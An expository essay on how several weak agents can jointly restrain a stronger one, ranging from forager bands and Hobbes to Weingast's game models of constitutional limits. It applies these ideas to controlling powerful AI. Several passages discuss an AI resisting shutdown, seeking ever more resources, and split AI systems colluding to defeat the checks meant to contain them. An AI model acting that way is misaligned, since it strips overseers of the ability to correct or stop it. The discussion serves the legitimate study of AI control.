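# The general control problem: how many weak agents can control a stronger one

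## What the general control problem is

The general control problem is the question of whether several weak agents can together limit a strong one that none of them could stop alone, and how they could do so without handing the power to a new master. It arises in small hunter-gatherer bands, between states and their subjects, and now between people and highly capable AI systems.

A case from the Kalahari Desert illustrates the problem. In *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari*, the anthropologist Richard Lee (1969) describes the end of a long stay among the Ju/'hoansi, whom outsiders then called the !Kung Bushmen. He bought them the biggest ox he could find for Christmas, but one visitor after another told him it was a bag of bones. It turned out to have two inches of fat, and everybody laughed. A hunter named Tomazo later explained that the band treats all its successful hunters this way. A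 young man who kills much meat comes to think of himself as a chief and of the others as his servants, and "someday his pride will make him kill somebody". So his companions belittle his meat early, before his pride leads to violence.

The best hunter in a band feeds the others and is also the man they would least like to fight. He might beat any one of them, but he cannot easily fight them all, or keep living among them if they all turn against him.

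The subjects of a state are in a similar position. One person who refuses to pay a tax loses to the police and the courts, but if most people refuse at once, the state may lack the officers to compel them and the money to pay the officers. People may be in a weaker position against AI. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, a primer on AI risk, points out that people keep control of gorillas, elephants and tigers through tools, numbers and cunning. The computer scientist Stuart Russell coined the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines far more intelligent than themselves. Such machines would be more cunning than people and would probably have better tools. People might not outnumber them either, because a program can be copied.

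### Three conditions

The economist Joshua Gans has given the AI case an exact definition, which the general problem can borrow. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, considers a person of strength *s* who can switch on an AI of strength *s*<sub>A</sub>. Strength has one narrow meaning: a stronger agent can take whatever a weaker one holds. The person has a control problem if the AI's interests differ from their own, if the AI wants more resources than the person and everybody weaker hold between them, and if *s*<sub>A</sub> is greater than *s*. Nobody switches on a hunter or a king, and the weak are usually many, so the general version needs slightly looser terms:

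1. The strong agent's interests differ from those of the others.
2. It wants more than they would leave it.
3. It is stronger than each of them.

Without the first condition there is no control problem, because the strong agent already does what the others would ask of it. Gans makes this point about a well-known model in which an AI lets a person keep its off-switch. The AI in that model shares the person's interests and accepts that the person may know something it does not, so it has no reason to resist being switched off.

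Without the second, the interests still differ but nobody needs to fight over them. A hunter who wants the best cut of every kill threatens no one if his band would gladly give it to him. Likewise, in Gans's model, an AI that wants less than everything leaves something for the rest. This may not be very reassuring about AI, however. Gans repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an AI with even a modest goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips, might use ever more resources on checking its work, because it could never be quite certain that it had counted correctly.

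If the third condition fails, some single agent can stop the offender, and no joint action is necessary. But the control problem may soon return, because that agent may be the next strong one.

### Stronger than each, or stronger than all

The third condition compares the strong agent with the others one at a time, so it leaves open whether the strong agent would also beat them together. Suppose four weak agents each have a strength of 2, and the strengths of agents who act together add up.

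| Strength of the strong agent | Against one weak agent (2) | Smallest coalition that beats it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | wins | three agents (6) |
| 7 | wins | all four (8) |
| 9 | wins | none |

All three rows meet the third condition, but the weak agents have a remedy in only two of them. At 5 they can succeed without a member who is afraid or bribed, while at 7 they need every member.

Much of the dispute about the control problem is over which row describes the world. Gans, following an earlier economic model, rules out coalitions by assumption, so an agent stronger than each of the others takes everything in every row. This makes the model tractable but removes the weak agents' main resource. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks 2023) argues that coalitions are the best defence against a power-seeking AI, but that they work only while no single agent is stronger than the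 rest combined, and it warns that power often gathers in very few hands. People who expect AI to stay at 5 or 7 will therefore ask how to build the coalition, while those who expect it to reach 9 will think the question pointless.

Real strengths do not add so neatly, and a simple sum can underestimate or overestimate a group of weaker agents. Spears and clubs let physically weaker men kill at a distance, an equalising effect that Boehm, in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, puts near the origin of human equality. At Cajamarca in 1532, however, the larger group lost. Freestone recalls in *The perennial alignment problem* that Francisco Pizarro had 168 men there and the Inca ruler Atahualpa had several thousand close at hand. That day the Spaniards captured Atahualpa and killed seven thousand of his people without losing a man.

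### Control and alignment

Control is the ability to limit what an agent does, whether or not it wants to be limited. An agent is aligned when its own aims already lead it to act as the others wish. Alignment removes the first of the three conditions, the conflict of interests, whereas control leaves the conflict in place and stops the strong agent from winning it.

Control and alignment can each exist without the other. A forum post, *Separating the "control problem" from the "alignment problem"*, illustrates this with two superheroes. A Superman who works for humanity but refuses any device that could stop him is aligned but uncontrolled. Homelander, a murderous counterpart from the series *The Boys*, would be controlled but misaligned if people had forced a kill switch on him.

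Even people who had Superman could have reasons to want the switch. One reason is moral. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of any agent's *capacity* to interfere arbitrarily, whether or not the agent uses it. By that standard, as Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor dominates its citizens if they cannot effectively contest what it does. Freestone gives a more practical reason. People judge a ruler's values from speeches, writings and conduct before the ruler has power, and sometimes they judge wrongly.

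Both reasons show that control is worth having, but not that it is achievable. The forum post itself concludes that monitoring, capability limits and kill switches would probably be useless against an AI far beyond human abilities, and that people may have to accept aligned machines they can't really control.

AI researchers also use the term corrigibility for an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown even when it could resist. A corrigible machine would look controlled from the outside, but the control would depend on the machine's own willingness, so corrigibility belongs under alignment, as one aim an agent might have. Rost notes that it is an open question whether corrigibility can survive in a system capable of resisting.

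Some writers use "control" more broadly. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that the literature on loss of control rarely defines the word, and propose defining it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In that sense, people could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. The general control problem is narrower because it concerns limits on a particular strong agent. Their observation that control is relative to whoever holds it still applies, since one group may have control in a situation where another has lost it.

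### Why one controller is not enough

Bostrom's definition of the control problem, which Gans quotes, concerns a project that is building a superintelligence and wants to be sure that the machine will not harm the project's interests. The definition leaves out everyone outside the project. Korinek and Balwit identify the same gap in alignment in *Aligned with Whom?*. They distinguish direct alignment, where an AI accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which accounts for the AI's effects on larger groups or on society. An AI could do exactly what its operator wants and still be disastrous for other people.

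Giving one weak agent sole command of the strong agent can recreate the control problem and make it worse, as the numbers from the table show. Suppose the strong agent has strength 5 and one of the four weak agents gains command of it. Together they have strength 7, while the remaining three weak agents have 6. Those three could have beaten the strong agent on its own, but they cannot beat the pair. If the new master's interests differ from theirs and its appetite is large, all three conditions hold again, with the new master in the strong agent's place.

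This is why decentralised control is of interest. Many agents hold it jointly, and none can use it alone. A simple form would be a rule that the strong agent may act only when three of the four weak agents agree. Such a rule divides the authority to direct the strong agent but leaves the agent itself whole.

Another remedy is to split the strong agent up. An agent of strength 9, too strong for all four weak agents together, might become three agents of strength 3. Each of these can still beat any single weak agent, but any two weak agents, with a combined strength of 4, can stop it.

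The two remedies also fail in different ways. A voting rule cannot enforce itself, so if an agent of strength 9 stops honouring the vote, the four voters cannot make it obey. The rule also fails if enough of the voters conspire. Splitting fails through collusion, meaning secret or tacit cooperation between agents that were supposed to check one another. If three parts of strength 3 act together, they again amount to an agent of strength 9.

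### Two reasons why the weak may not act

Even where a coalition would win, its members may never form it. They can fail in two ways, and the cures differ.

In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if enough of them acted, but each does better by letting the others act. Hendrycks gives the example of overfishing. No fisher wants the fish to run out, but one boat's restraint makes almost no difference, so each catches as much as it can. Suppose the four weak agents could take turns watching the strong one. Each watcher prevents harm worth 2 to each of the four, and loses 3 in time and sleep. One agent's result then depends on what the other three do, as follows.

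| | The other three watch | The other three do not |
|---|---|---|
| This agent watches | 5 | −1 |
| This agent does not | 6 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, the agent is better off by 1 if it does not watch. All four can work this out, so nobody watches, and each ends with 0 when each could have had 5. Telling them this will not help, because they already know it. A penalty of more than 1 for not watching would help, but somebody has to impose it, and each agent would rather leave that burden to someone else too.

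In a coordination problem, each agent wants to act only if enough others do, so the outcome depends on what the agents expect of each other. Suppose the strong agent has strength 7, so that the four weak agents can overcome it only if they all act together. If all four act, each gains 4. If any of them doesn't, those who act lose 6 each. An agent that doesn't act gets 0 regardless.

| | The other three come | The other three stay at home |
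|---|---|---|
| This agent comes | 4 | −6 |
| This agent stays at home | 0 | 0 |

No agent here gains by letting the others do the work. If an agent is sure the others will come, it will come too, and if it is sure they won't, it will stay at home, so either outcome can be stable. If it is unsure, coming is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others come is above 60 per cent. Even if each of the other three will come with a probability of 80 per cent, independently, the chance that all three come is only about 51 per cent, so a careful agent stays at home.

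A public signal that everybody sees, and knows the others have seen, can solve this second problem with almost no effort, but it doesn't help with the first. Conversely, a ruler who keeps people from learning one another's intentions can preserve a coordination problem without punishing anybody. Boehm describes a version of the coordination problem among foragers. If a bare majority punishes an offender and his allies defend him, the band splits into factions, and the quarrel does more damage than the offence did. So the members need to agree before they act, and much of the work is finding out whether they do.

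### A scattered literature and five answers

The general control problem has no founding text, and its parts are studied in several literatures that seldom cite one another. Anthropologists study it among foragers. Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, interprets foragers' equality as followers dominating their leaders, and *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* connects that equality with the security that would-be subordinates find in a group-wide coalition. Political theorists study the state, economists model power and delegation, and AI researchers study machines. Rost found no theory that directly addressed bounded rule by a superintelligence and had to draw on five bodies of work.

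A few writers have connected these cases. Hendrycks puts Boehm's foragers, Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan and cooperating AIs into one argument. Elsner (2024), in *The state as a model for AI control and alignment*, treats states as existing superhuman agents from which we can learn about artificial ones. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) extends James Madison's checks and balances to a system of AI, people, states and enterprises. Freestone's short essay covers stone-throwing hominins, the rowers of the Athenian navy and military drones. There is dispute over whether the cases are similar enough for lessons from one to apply to another.

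This work has produced five answers. The first is that the weak can prevail by acting as a coalition, because numbers can outweigh strength. The second is that the weak can agree beforehand which acts they will all resist. This can make a limit self-enforcing, meaning that nobody able to break it gains by doing so. The third relies on the strong agent's need for the work, support or consent of the weak. The fourth, the constitutional answer, is to divide government into parts with the power and the motive to check one another. The fifth applies a similar idea to AI by spreading capability over rival systems, in the hope that they will restrain one another and not collude. The opposing view is that no outside check works if the capability gap, the distance between what the strong agent can do or understand and what the weak can, is large enough. Safety would then have to come from what the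 strong agent itself wants.

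## The view that numbers can outweigh strength

Even the strongest person has to sleep, and a few weaker people who agree on a plan can kill him. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made this the starting point of his political theory in *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that nature has made people so nearly equal that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by secret plotting or by joining others who are in the same danger. Anthropologists have since described many small societies in which weaker members join together to limit the strongest, and these societies supply most of the evidence that such coalitions can work.

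### What the premise does in Hobbes's argument

The premise rules out a natural ruler. In *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, a later chapter of the same book, Hobbes considers what would follow if the premise were false. If there had been a man of "Power Irresistible", he would have had no reason not to rule everybody as he saw fit. Hobbes attributes such power only to God. In terms of the earlier table, where four weak agents have a strength of 2 each, his view is that no human's strength reaches 9, which would exceed their combined 8.

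He argues that the power to combine threatens the weak as well as the strong. Because people are roughly equal in ability, each can hope to get what he wants, and two who want the same thing become enemies. A man who plants good land can expect others to unite to take it and perhaps kill him, and the new owners then face the same danger. The safest course for each is to strike first and subdue as many others as he can. Without a common power over them all, people therefore live in a war of every man against every man.

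Hobbes also doubted that a defensive coalition could last. Its members disagree about how to use their strength and hinder one another, so a few people who do agree can subdue them. If they defeat a common enemy, they quarrel afterwards. He thought that people, unlike bees and ants, cooperate only by agreement, and that an agreement needs somebody to enforce it. He proposed giving everyone's strength to one man or one assembly, which would end the quarrels among the weak by creating an agent that none of them could stop.

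Hobbes named "the savage people in many places of America" as an example of life without such a power. He did not describe any of them in detail, but ethnographers later did. Christopher Boehm's survey of how followers treat their leaders covers 48 societies, 23 of them American.

### How a band controls a strong man

Boehm calls his theory the reverse dominance hierarchy. Chimpanzees have an ordinary dominance hierarchy, in which the strongest individuals bully the rest. Boehm thinks that people in small human societies also want to dominate one another, but that they dislike being dominated and have found a way to prevent it. In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, Boehm (1999) writes that "the weak combine forces to actively dominate the strong". Many anthropologists had supposed that these societies had no hierarchy at all, because nomads cannot pile up wealth or because their food is scattered.

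Boehm's 1993 article describes what they do to a man who oversteps. From mild to severe, the main sanctions are:

1. Ridicule. When a would-be chief among the Hadza of Tanzania tried to persuade others to work for him, they openly showed that he amused them.
2. Disobedience. If a headman among the Iban of Borneo gives an order, nobody listens. The Arapaho of North America let a chief who had lost their respect keep his title, and ignored him.
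3. Ostracism. Boehm found a report of this only for the Mbuti of central Africa, though he suspects that it sometimes went along with removing a leader from his position.
4. Desertion. Among the Nambicuara of Brazil, families left a chief who demanded too much or could not keep them fed, and joined another band.
5. Execution. The Baruya of New Guinea killed a man of high status who had begun to take his neighbours' livestock and force their wives to have sex with him.

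The mild sanctions work partly because severe ones may follow. A prudent leader who hears people grumbling can guess this and backs down early, so a visiting ethnographer may see no conflict at all.

Execution poses a special difficulty because the dead man's relatives may want revenge. In parts of New Guinea, the other members of the community avoid this by secretly persuading the man's own kin to kill him, so that nobody is left with a duty to avenge him.

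### What the survey can show

Boehm reviewed accounts of about 200 politically independent societies. Roughly half contained nothing specific about how leaders and followers dealt with one another, and many others contained only hints. That left 48 societies with clear evidence that people had deliberately restrained someone. In 38 of these, people had broken off relations with a domineering person or removed him from leadership. In 28, they had used social pressure, and many societies did both. Ethnographers reported killings in 11.

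The offences fit the theory fairly well. Of the 47 that the accounts mention, 27 involved someone being too aggressive or a leader dominating others. In another 10, a leader was ineffective, showed partiality or failed to respond to his followers. Only 5 involved stinginess or hoarding.

In a comment printed with the article, the anthropologist Steve Rayner pointed out that Boehm had kept only the accounts with unequivocal evidence of deliberate sanctions, so it was no surprise that they supported his hypothesis. Boehm replied that most of the discarded accounts lacked information and did not contradict him. He had also looked for failures and reported the few he found. In one, a Greenland man with a reputation for supernatural power murdered several people, and his group treated him with great respect. Boehm said he would happily settle for calling egalitarian behaviour widespread rather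 than universal.

Rayner's point means that the 11 societies out of 48 are not a rate of execution, and that nobody can calculate from this sample how often coalitions fail. But the survey establishes that the practice exists in very different places, among herders and settled farmers as well as foragers.

Two other commentators questioned Boehm's interpretation of the sanctions. Susan Kent had described how people in a recently settled Kalahari community beat up an aggressive man, and she thought they were punishing a deviant, not a would-be leader. Boehm saw no need to choose, because people who believe in equality regard a domineering leader as a deviant. The motive matters little for the control problem, since the beating restrained the man either way. Robert Dentan asked how people who run away from an oppressor can be said to dominate him. Boehm partly agreed, but said that a deserted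 leader knows where to find the group and could regain his position if nothing else stood in his way.

Jonathan Hill objected that the equality of the native peoples of lowland South America makes sense only in light of the epidemics, conquest and loss of land they have survived. If he is right, their behaviour is still evidence that a coalition can restrain a strong man, but it is weaker evidence about how people lived in the distant past.

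### Weapons and language

Apes also form coalitions against dominant individuals, but according to *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, these are usually small and short-lived. Human coalitions can include a whole band and permanently prevent its strongest men from dominating. A review of Boehm's book in American Scientist (2000) lists weapons, intelligence, language and morality as the keys to his explanation of the change.

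Weapons and language both ease the attackers' coordination problem. In the earlier example, each attacker gained 4 from success and lost 6 from failure, so joining made sense only if the chance that all the others would join was above 60 per cent. Having spears and attacking while the strong agent is asleep reduce the loss from failure. If the loss falls from 6 to 1, a chance above 20 per cent is enough. Language raises the chance itself, because people who have discussed the attack know better who will join.

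Weapons help the strong man too, but they help most whoever chooses when to attack. Among the Hadza, one man acting alone can kill by stealth with little risk to himself, which is the "secret machination" that Hobbes mentioned alongside confederacy.

In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, the primatologist Richard Wrangham (2021) argues that killings in which a group agrees in advance on a particular victim played a large part in human evolution. He says that no other vertebrate, including chimpanzees, kills this way, and that it matters because it lets a coalition kill an antisocial individual at little risk to its members. He argues that such killings have removed the most aggressive men for at least 12,000 generations, and that people have become tamer as a result, much as domestic animals did.

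The evolutionary claim is much less secure than the claim about cost. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, reviewed nine competing explanations of why people became less aggressive. His own, the execution hypothesis, has no direct measurements behind it. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes his admission that nobody can calculate past rates of execution. He supports the hypothesis by pointing out that human societies lack the alpha males found in other primates. But if living men hold would-be alphas down with ridicule and threats, as Boehm's theory says, the absence of alphas does not show that earlier killings bred them out.

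If Wrangham is right, control also explains less of the peace in forager bands than it appears to. Selection would have changed what men want, so some of that peace would come from alignment. A strong agent that had not gone through such selection might be harder to restrain by the same means.

When killing is easy, people are also in more danger from one another. *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation* cites a study of 22 homicides among the !Kung before outside authorities imposed their law, four of which were interpreted as community-sanctioned killings of violent or disruptive people. SIUE's *Boehm*, a set of lecture notes on Boehm's work, compares the homicide rate in such societies to that of some American inner cities and lists adultery and revenge as the usual causes. Hobbes had a point about the danger that people without a ruler pose to one another,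 though he was too pessimistic about whether they can stay united against aggressors.

### Why a bystander would take the victim's side

Bruce Knauft, another of Boehm's commentators, asked why people who are often only distant relatives would cooperate in this way, when evolution should favour those who leave the risk to others. Gavrilets (2012), in *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome*, offers an answer with a mathematical model. Its individuals live in groups, differ in fighting ability, and compete for resources and offspring. The stronger take from the weaker and so leave more descendants. Gavrilets shows that, under fairly general conditions, every member of the group benefits if somebody stops a stronger member from taking from a weaker one.

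A bystander can lose from a theft that leaves its own food untouched, as a simplified calculation (not Gavrilets's own) shows. Suppose five individuals each hold 2 units of food, and each one's share of the next generation is proportional to the square of what it holds. Each starts with a 20 per cent share. If one takes a unit from another, the two hold 3 and 1, and the sum of the squares rises from 20 to 22. The share of each of the three bystanders falls to 4/22, or about 18 per cent, because the thief's extra offspring displace some of theirs.

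The bystanders in this example lose about 9 per cent of their share. In a group of fifty they would lose only about 1 per cent, which fits Gavrilets's finding that the effect is strongest in small groups. The loss also depends on the squaring, since the bystanders would lose nothing if success were proportional to food.

In the model, selection can therefore favour individuals who side with the victim, even if they are not altruists. Science on Religion's *The evolution of egalitarianism* (2013) quotes Gavrilets as saying that the benefits of helping are "direct but delayed". But the result depends on coalitions being highly effective against bullies. The model can explain why the weak would want to combine where combining works, but evidence that it works has to come from elsewhere. Each bystander would also still prefer that somebody else took the risk.

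In another model, language is the cause. Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, gave their individuals only a desire to dominate and a resentment of being dominated. When these individuals have little capacity for language, they settle into an ordinary hierarchy. As that capacity grows, gossip allows resentful individuals to form coalitions, which make the top position increasingly hard to hold. The hierarchy then collapses suddenly, and a coalition of the whole population becomes dominant. If real groups behave like this, better communication might not help the weak at first, until a further modest improvement lets them overturn the hierarchy.

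### Where the coalition stops working

All this evidence comes from small groups, typically of a few dozen to a few hundred people. Boehm suspects that these groups are small partly because they are egalitarian. A weak leader cannot hold a large community together, so it splits, and the new communities are too small to develop lasting factions. Their members can therefore keep uniting against anyone who tries to dominate them. Models also link small group size to equality. For example, *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* uses the hawk-dove game, in which individuals either fight over a resource or give way.

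Members of a small group can also see what a strong man is doing and hear what the others think of him. They must keep some of their talk from him, at least when they are planning to kill him. Sharing information while keeping it secret from him would be difficult among thousands of strangers, or if he were a ruler with informers.

Another condition is that people can leave, and families can desert a bad chief only if they can feed and defend themselves elsewhere. Boehm notes that a community may stay together even after it has grown large enough for factions if the land supports many people in one place and war makes splitting up dangerous.

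Agriculture made such conditions common, and hierarchy returned. According to Boehm, people were basically egalitarian until about 12,000 years ago, and by about 5,000 years ago more and more of them lived under hereditary chiefs. Some chiefdoms grew into the first civilisations, often with despotic rulers. Boehm does not claim to know exactly how this happened, but he suggests that people accept a strong leader in return for protection or a share of stored food, and that opposing him becomes much riskier once he has power.

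His remarks on assassination point to another part of the explanation. A community can easily kill an overbearing leader if he has no bodyguards or loyal police. A leader who has them heads a coalition of his own. It may win even though it is smaller than the rest of the population, as Hobbes expected a few people who agree to defeat many who do not. In Montenegro the tribes resisted centralisation from 1796 to 1850, until a leader of their confederation used brute force and the tribal system collapsed.

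Even then, subjects kept some power. Boehm cites John Beattie's survey of African kingdoms, where people could boycott, depose, abandon or rebel against a ruler. These powers limited what kings did but did not end kingship.

So the record of coalitions controlling stronger individuals is long but comes only from small groups. It is also partly inferred, since Boehm's claims about prehistory rest largely on comparing living foragers with apes. Anyone who applies the foragers' example to AI, as Hendrycks does, has to explain what would replace the small group.

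### Whether the coalition is a new master

A possible objection is that a successful coalition solves the control problem by becoming the strong agent itself. Boehm's own wording can be read this way. He writes that under a reverse dominance hierarchy "the rank and file itself manages to dominate". Calmettes and Weiss describe the male hunters of a forager band as its "collective alpha".

The best reply is that such a coalition has no permanent leaders or fixed membership. The men who join against a bully this year may be its targets next year, so each has a reason not to make it more dangerous than necessary. No one can direct it alone, which makes it a form of decentralised control. Boehm makes a similar distinction in his reply to Rayner. When subjects replace an abusive king with a better one, the hierarchy keeps its structure. He uses the term "reverse dominance hierarchy" only for groups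 that continuously deny power to their strongest individuals.

This reply addresses the fear of a new individual ruler, but it does much less for a person whom the whole group has turned against. By Pettit's definition of freedom, the band dominates each member unless he can effectively contest what it does to him, and he cannot do that if his neighbours come for him while he is asleep. The group may also be mistaken about the danger. For example, the Iliaura of Australia handed a man over to a vengeance party from another people because he was quarrelsome and "strong in magic".

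The reply also doesn't help people outside the coalition, because a coalition of equals can keep any one man from ruling the others and still rule everyone else. Boehm defines the equals in these societies as the people who take full part in group decisions. They never include children, and in many of the societies they include women only partly or not at all. He notes that men may firmly control their wives, and that families often treat young women and younger men as property when arranging marriages.

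Members have a protection that outsiders may lack, because where relatives avenge a killing, the coalition has to win over the target's own kin, the people most likely to take his side. An accusation that only his rivals believe will probably not persuade his relatives.

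## The view that limits hold when the weak agree on them

Most subjects of a state never meet, so they cannot decide what to do about a ruler by talking, as foragers can with a bully. Together they are usually strong enough to bring down their ruler, and some political scientists argue that they mainly lack a shared idea of when to do it. If people agreed beforehand which acts they would all resist, a ruler would expect to lose by committing those acts and would hold back without anybody having to fight.

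The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, modeled this argument as a game. He treats protecting citizens' rights as a coordination problem among citizens, which is hard to solve because their situations differ. In his view, limits on the state last only if officials believe that respecting them serves their own interest.

### A sovereign and two groups

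A sovereign faces two groups of citizens, A and B, and can take wealth from one, both or neither. Each group then accepts the sovereign's choice or challenges it, without knowing what the other will do. A challenge is costly and succeeds only if both groups join in, so the sovereign needs at least one group to accept. The same was true of the strong agent of strength 7 in the earlier table, which the weak agents could beat only if all of them took part.

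The table illustrates this with payoffs from *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012), which adapted the game for laboratory experiments. Each cell lists the payoffs to the sovereign, group A and group B, in that order.

| The sovereign's choice | At most one group challenges | Both groups challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Respects both | 6, 8, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
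| Takes from A, shares with B | 8, 2, 9 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from B, shares with A | 8, 9, 2 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from both | 12, 2, 2 | 0, 7, 7 |

A group that challenges alone gets 1 less than in the middle column. When the sovereign takes from a group, the group loses 6 but the sovereign gets only 3, because half the wealth is wasted. If the sovereign takes from only one group, it gives 1 of those 3 to the other.

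Suppose they play only once, and the sovereign takes from A. B gets 9 if it stays out. If it challenges, it gets 7 when A challenges too and 8 when A does not, so B stays out whatever A does. A can predict this, and challenging alone would leave it with 1 instead of 2, so A gives in too and the sovereign keeps its 8. Divide and rule is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Respecting both groups is not an equilibrium, because it would bring the sovereign only 6.

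Taking from both groups is riskier for the sovereign. Each group then gets 7 if both challenge, 1 if it challenges alone and 2 if it accepts, so it should challenge if it thinks the other has more than a one in six chance of challenging. But the sovereign can still succeed if neither group expects the other to challenge.

Rulers and citizens usually deal with each other repeatedly, which changes B's calculation. Suppose that each group challenges every violation, whoever the victim is, as long as the other has always done the same. If either ever lets a violation pass, both stop resisting and the sovereign takes from both in every later round. When the sovereign attacks A, B can still gain 2 by staying out, getting 9 instead of 7, but it then loses 6 in every later round, getting 2 instead of 8.

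Those losses matter more to B the more it cares about the future. If B values a payoff in the next round at a quarter of the same payoff now, one in the round after that at a sixteenth, and so on, the losses add up to 6 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2, which cancels the gain. If B cares about the future more than that, it will defend A.

The sovereign can foresee this. It would get 0 in that round from a violation and 6 from restraint, so it respects both groups, although it would still prefer 12. The limit is therefore self-enforcing. This is control rather than alignment, because the sovereign's aims have not changed.

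Repetition does not rule out the bad outcome, however. Suppose the sovereign takes from A in every round, whatever has happened before, and the groups resist only when it attacks both at once. Here too, none of the three can gain by acting differently on its own. So the same people, with the same strength and interests, can live under limited government or divide and rule, depending on what they expect of one another.

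### What a written rule adds

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that people each choose it because they expect the others to choose it too. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station might both go to the big clock, even if they never agreed to meet there.

A constitution can work in the same way, even though its text has no force of its own. If it forbids taxes without parliament's consent, and everybody knows that everybody else has heard of the ban, each group can expect the other to resist when a king levies such a tax. A boundary between federal and regional powers can serve the same purpose.

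Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, and the events fit it well. In the early 1680s Charles II moved against the Whigs, who had tried to keep his Catholic brother James from the throne, and the Tories supported him. In terms of the table, he took from A and shared with B. After James became king, he also turned on the Tories, removing many from local office when they would not back his religious policy, so both groups were now victims. In 1688 leading men from both parties invited the Dutch prince William of Orange to intervene, and James fled. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed as illegal things James had done, such as suspending laws and raising money without Parliament's consent. Whigs and Tories still disagreed on much else, but they now had a common list of acts that a king must not commit.

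William had arrived with an army, and the English might not have succeeded with the list alone. The settlement also left some people out, for instance by barring Catholics from the throne. In the game, A defends B because A will need B's help later, but neither has the same reason to defend a third group that is too weak to affect the outcome.

The American election of 1800 is a clearer case of people defending a limit against their own side. The Federalists were in power, and James Madison and Thomas Jefferson feared that the Constitution had failed. According to an Econlib post on Weingast's work, the Constitution survived partly because enough Federalist voters agreed with Jefferson that their party was using its powers illegitimately. These voters were in B's position, and they chose to challenge by changing sides and voting President John Adams out.

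### Enforcement by ordinary people

Rebellion is too drastic a penalty for breaking most rules. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) extends the argument to law in general and to milder penalties that ordinary people can impose, such as refusing to cooperate with an offender or damaging his reputation. Foragers use similar sanctions against a domineering hunter.

Hadfield and Weingast think that law requires a common scheme for deciding which acts deserve punishment, and an institution that can announce what the scheme requires. The institution does not need to command any police, as long as people expect one another to act on its announcements. Hadfield and Weingast think that most other explanations of law assume too much. Many scholars start from a government that already punishes offenders effectively, which does not help a country that lacks one. Others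 start from people who already like to follow rules or treat each other fairly, without explaining where these preferences come from.

They predict that this will work only if the institution has qualities such as clarity, openness, stability and universality. Political philosophers usually value these qualities because they make law fairer, but the same qualities also help people coordinate.

In the earlier coordination example, the careful agent stayed at home because each of the other three had only an 80 per cent chance of coming. Suppose the chance was that low because the rule was vague, so that each of them had a one-in-five chance of missing a violation. If a clearer rule raises the 80 per cent to 95, the chance that all three come rises to about 86 per cent, and the careful agent joins them.

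Openness matters because people have no reason to expect help from strangers under a rule that only officials have seen. People also need time to learn what others will do, so a rule that changes every few months is not much better than a secret one. Universality matters more for people's motives. Someone who makes a sacrifice to defend a stranger may hope for the same help one day, but people the rule doesn't protect have no such help to hope for.

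People can also use joint disobedience selectively. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk, 2019) considers wealthy and powerful people who compete with one another. Restraint among them is a collective action problem, so they want a state strong enough to punish those who defect, but such a state could also rob them.

Ertürk's solution depends on how much the ruler loses by carrying out a threat. If the ruler would lose more by punishing an offender than by ignoring the offence, nobody will take the threat seriously, and the loss from punishing grows with the number of people who disobey. The elites can therefore obey when a threat serves them all, which makes it more credible, and disobey together when it does not. This lets them keep a useful ruler while limiting what the ruler can do, but only if they can already act together.

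### Elections as a signal

In Weingast's game both groups can see exactly what the sovereign has done. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, drops this assumption and asks why countries use elections at all. If people can force a ruler to hold elections by threatening to revolt, they might as well use the threat to get good policies directly. Some earlier models explain elections as a way for rival parties to take turns in power, but Fearon points out that tossing a coin would work better.

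Fearon's answer is that citizens know too little about one another. In his model, a ruler divides a fixed amount of wealth among many citizens and keeps the rest. Citizens lose something by protesting, and the ruler falls only if enough of them protest. Suppose 50 of 100 citizens must protest to bring him down, and he has robbed 60. Each victim knows only about his own loss and cannot tell whether he is one of 60 victims or one of five, so they all stay at home. Fearon shows that when citizens see only their own share and small protests go unnoticed, every equilibrium leaves them with nothing.

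Regular elections help in two ways. First, the result combines what people know separately, so if all sixty victims vote against the ruler, everybody learns how many victims there are. Second, everyone expects the election on a known date, so if the ruler cancels it or rigs it blatantly, everyone notices at the same moment and knows that the others have noticed. With elections, the citizens can get as much from the ruler as they could if they saw all of the ruler's actions.

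Elections can also prevent needless revolts. Citizens may not know whether they are poor because the ruler is stealing or because the harvest failed. Without elections, they would sometimes have to rebel after a bad year, even against an honest ruler, because otherwise a ruler who steals could always blame the harvest. With elections, a ruler who loses and expects a revolt if he stays can leave instead.

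The signal is much weaker if the ruler cheats only a little. When he adds a few per cent to his vote, only some people will suspect fraud, and nobody can be sure how many. Fearon discusses partly rigged elections only informally.

### Disagreement about what counts as a violation

Written rules have a similar weakness. Calvert and Johnson (1998), in *Interpretation and Coordination in Constitutional Politics*, accept that a constitution coordinates people, but they criticise earlier theorists for treating it as a bargain that enforces itself once made. New cases keep arising, and earlier cases never completely settle them, so a constitution creates an unending series of coordination problems.

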